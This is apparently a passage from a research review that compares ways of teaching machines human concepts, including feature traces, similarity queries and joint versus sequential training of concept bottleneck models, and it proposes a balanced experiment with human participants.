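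CME had a different weakness, in that its concept accuracy fell as the task depended less on the exact concept values. The researchers gave its underlying network three tasks on dSprites: naming the shape, saying whether it was a heart, and saying whether exactly one of "heart" and "large" was true. CME did well on all three tasks, but a network that only has to recognise hearts doesn't need to distinguish squares from ellipses. This is a good reason to learn the representation before the task if other tasks will use it later.

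None of these methods learned concepts one at a time, so the comparison shows the value of direct labels but doesn't show whether teaching concepts separately helps. The label requirements are also out of date, since in 2026 Debole and colleagues got good results on pictures of 3D shapes with only 340 labelled images.

### Measured alignment in robots

Few robotics studies have measured how closely a learned representation matches a person's. The 2024 review by Bobu and colleagues describes three:

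- Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2022) trained an embedding on human task data together with proxy tasks. It was up to 60% better aligned than raw observations.
- In the feature-trace study, separately taught features had about a third of the error of raw observations. With noisy features from the simulator, the errors were about the same.
- In the similarity-query study, embeddings trained on enough human answers were usually better aligned than either raw observations or unsupervised embeddings. On the robot arm, unsupervised embeddings did no better than raw observations.

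These results suggest that human input about the representation helps if there is enough of it and it is accurate. They don't show that teaching features separately is better than learning them jointly, because no study compared a separately taught feature set with a supervised embedding.

The figure of one third comes from Bobu and colleagues, whose end-to-end network is what the review calls "raw observations." Their comparison measured the error of the final reward, but a robot can learn one reward correctly without having the features that the person used.

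In the mug example, distance to the laptop, d, and tilt, t, are each −1 or +1. The person wants the mug far away and upright, so the reward is d − t. A robot that stores only the number d − t has no reward error. But its best linear guess for the distance is half that number, which is off by 1 in two of the four situations, and its best linear guess for tilt is off by 1 in the same two.

The total squared error is therefore 4, and the alignment score is −4.0001, the same as for the robot with no feature for tilt. If the owner later wants an espresso close to the laptop but still upright, this robot can't represent the new reward, so a low error on one reward is weak evidence that the robot shares the person's representation.

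### What the comparisons mix together

Most of the direct comparisons change several things at once. Each cell that describes a difference starts with the method named first in its row.

| Comparison | Human input | Amount of data | When the machine learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces and end-to-end learning | Traces and a few demonstrations, or demonstrations alone | Fewer recorded states for feature traces | After the features, or together with the representation |
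| Similarity and preference answers | Judgements of similarity, or choices between paths | Same number of answers | After the embedding, or together with it |
| Bottleneck model and VAE | Concept labels, or pairs of pictures | Same share of annotated pictures | The bottleneck model learned a task, while the VAE didn't |
| Joint and sequential bottleneck training | Same labels | Same | Together with the concepts, or after them |

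The type of input matters because one movement records a whole trace, while each similarity answer is a separate decision. One activity may also be more tiring per minute than another. *Asking Smarter Questions* compared participants' workload ratings for preference questions with ratings for demonstrations from the study by Merker and colleagues. The questions had a lower overall workload, mainly because people didn't have to move the arm, and there was no evidence of more mental effort. But the ratings came from separate studies, so other differences between the studies may have affected the result.

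The effect of learning the task at the same time is easier to isolate because researchers can train a bottleneck model both ways on the same labels. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) reports such a test. Calibration error measures the gap between the model's confidence in its concepts and how often it is right. The last column gives the mutual information between concepts and classes; lower values indicate less leakage.

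| Training | Task accuracy | Calibration error | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 concepts, joint | 89.0% | 0.221 | 0.660 |
| 312 concepts, sequential | 77.1% | 0.020 | 0.321 |
| 112 concepts, joint | 82.8% | 0.213 | 0.716 |
| 112 concepts, sequential | 69.7% | 0.041 | 0.639 |

With the same human input, learning the task and the concepts together raised task accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points but made the model's confidence in its concepts much less reliable. The advantage of feature traces over end-to-end learning may therefore come partly from learning the features before the reward, rather than from teaching them one at a time.

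The same paper varied how many training images had annotations showing where the relevant parts were. The number of annotations affected whether the concepts used the right part of the image, but hardly changed task accuracy. Measuring only task accuracy could therefore miss most of what the extra annotation achieves.

### Interpretability and the missing experiment

Comparisons of interpretability rely more on judgement than on measurement. The 2024 review rates feature sets as highly interpretable and says that embeddings may be interpretable to the system designer, but doesn't test this with users. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) also argue that human labels give people more control over concepts and more reason to trust them, while unsupervised concepts scale better. They describe unsupervised models as low-trust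 "by definition", because nobody controls what the models learn.

This warning seems right, but labels don't guarantee interpretability either. Sinha and Zhang compare ten model designs on six properties, including protection against leakage, useful interventions, and concepts that depend on the right part of the image. No design has all six, and the original concept bottleneck model has none. Similarly, a feature that a novice teaches badly has a clear name, but its values can be wrong.

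Researchers could compare both approaches with the picture-rebuilding test by Ross and colleagues, because it works whether the machine learned its dimensions separately or jointly. They would need a way to turn the dimensions back into pictures or robot positions.

A search that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which people taught a machine the same concepts both ways and spent the same amount of time on each, though one may exist. The feature-trace study comes closest because Bobu and colleagues tried to balance the amount of data, but they counted recorded states instead of hours, and the method they compared it with did not learn named concepts.

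To compare the approaches fairly, researchers could randomly assign people to teach by feature traces or similarity queries, give both groups the same number of hours, and then have the robot learn the reward from the same demonstrations. Those hours would have to include time spent on checking and naming. Researchers could also use one set of concept labels to train both a separate network for each concept and a single network for all of them. Comparing the results would isolate the effect of joint training, but would not measure the effect of asking people for a different kind of input.

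The test with people should also include a feature that matters to participants but that the researchers don't mention, to see which kind of teaching reveals it.
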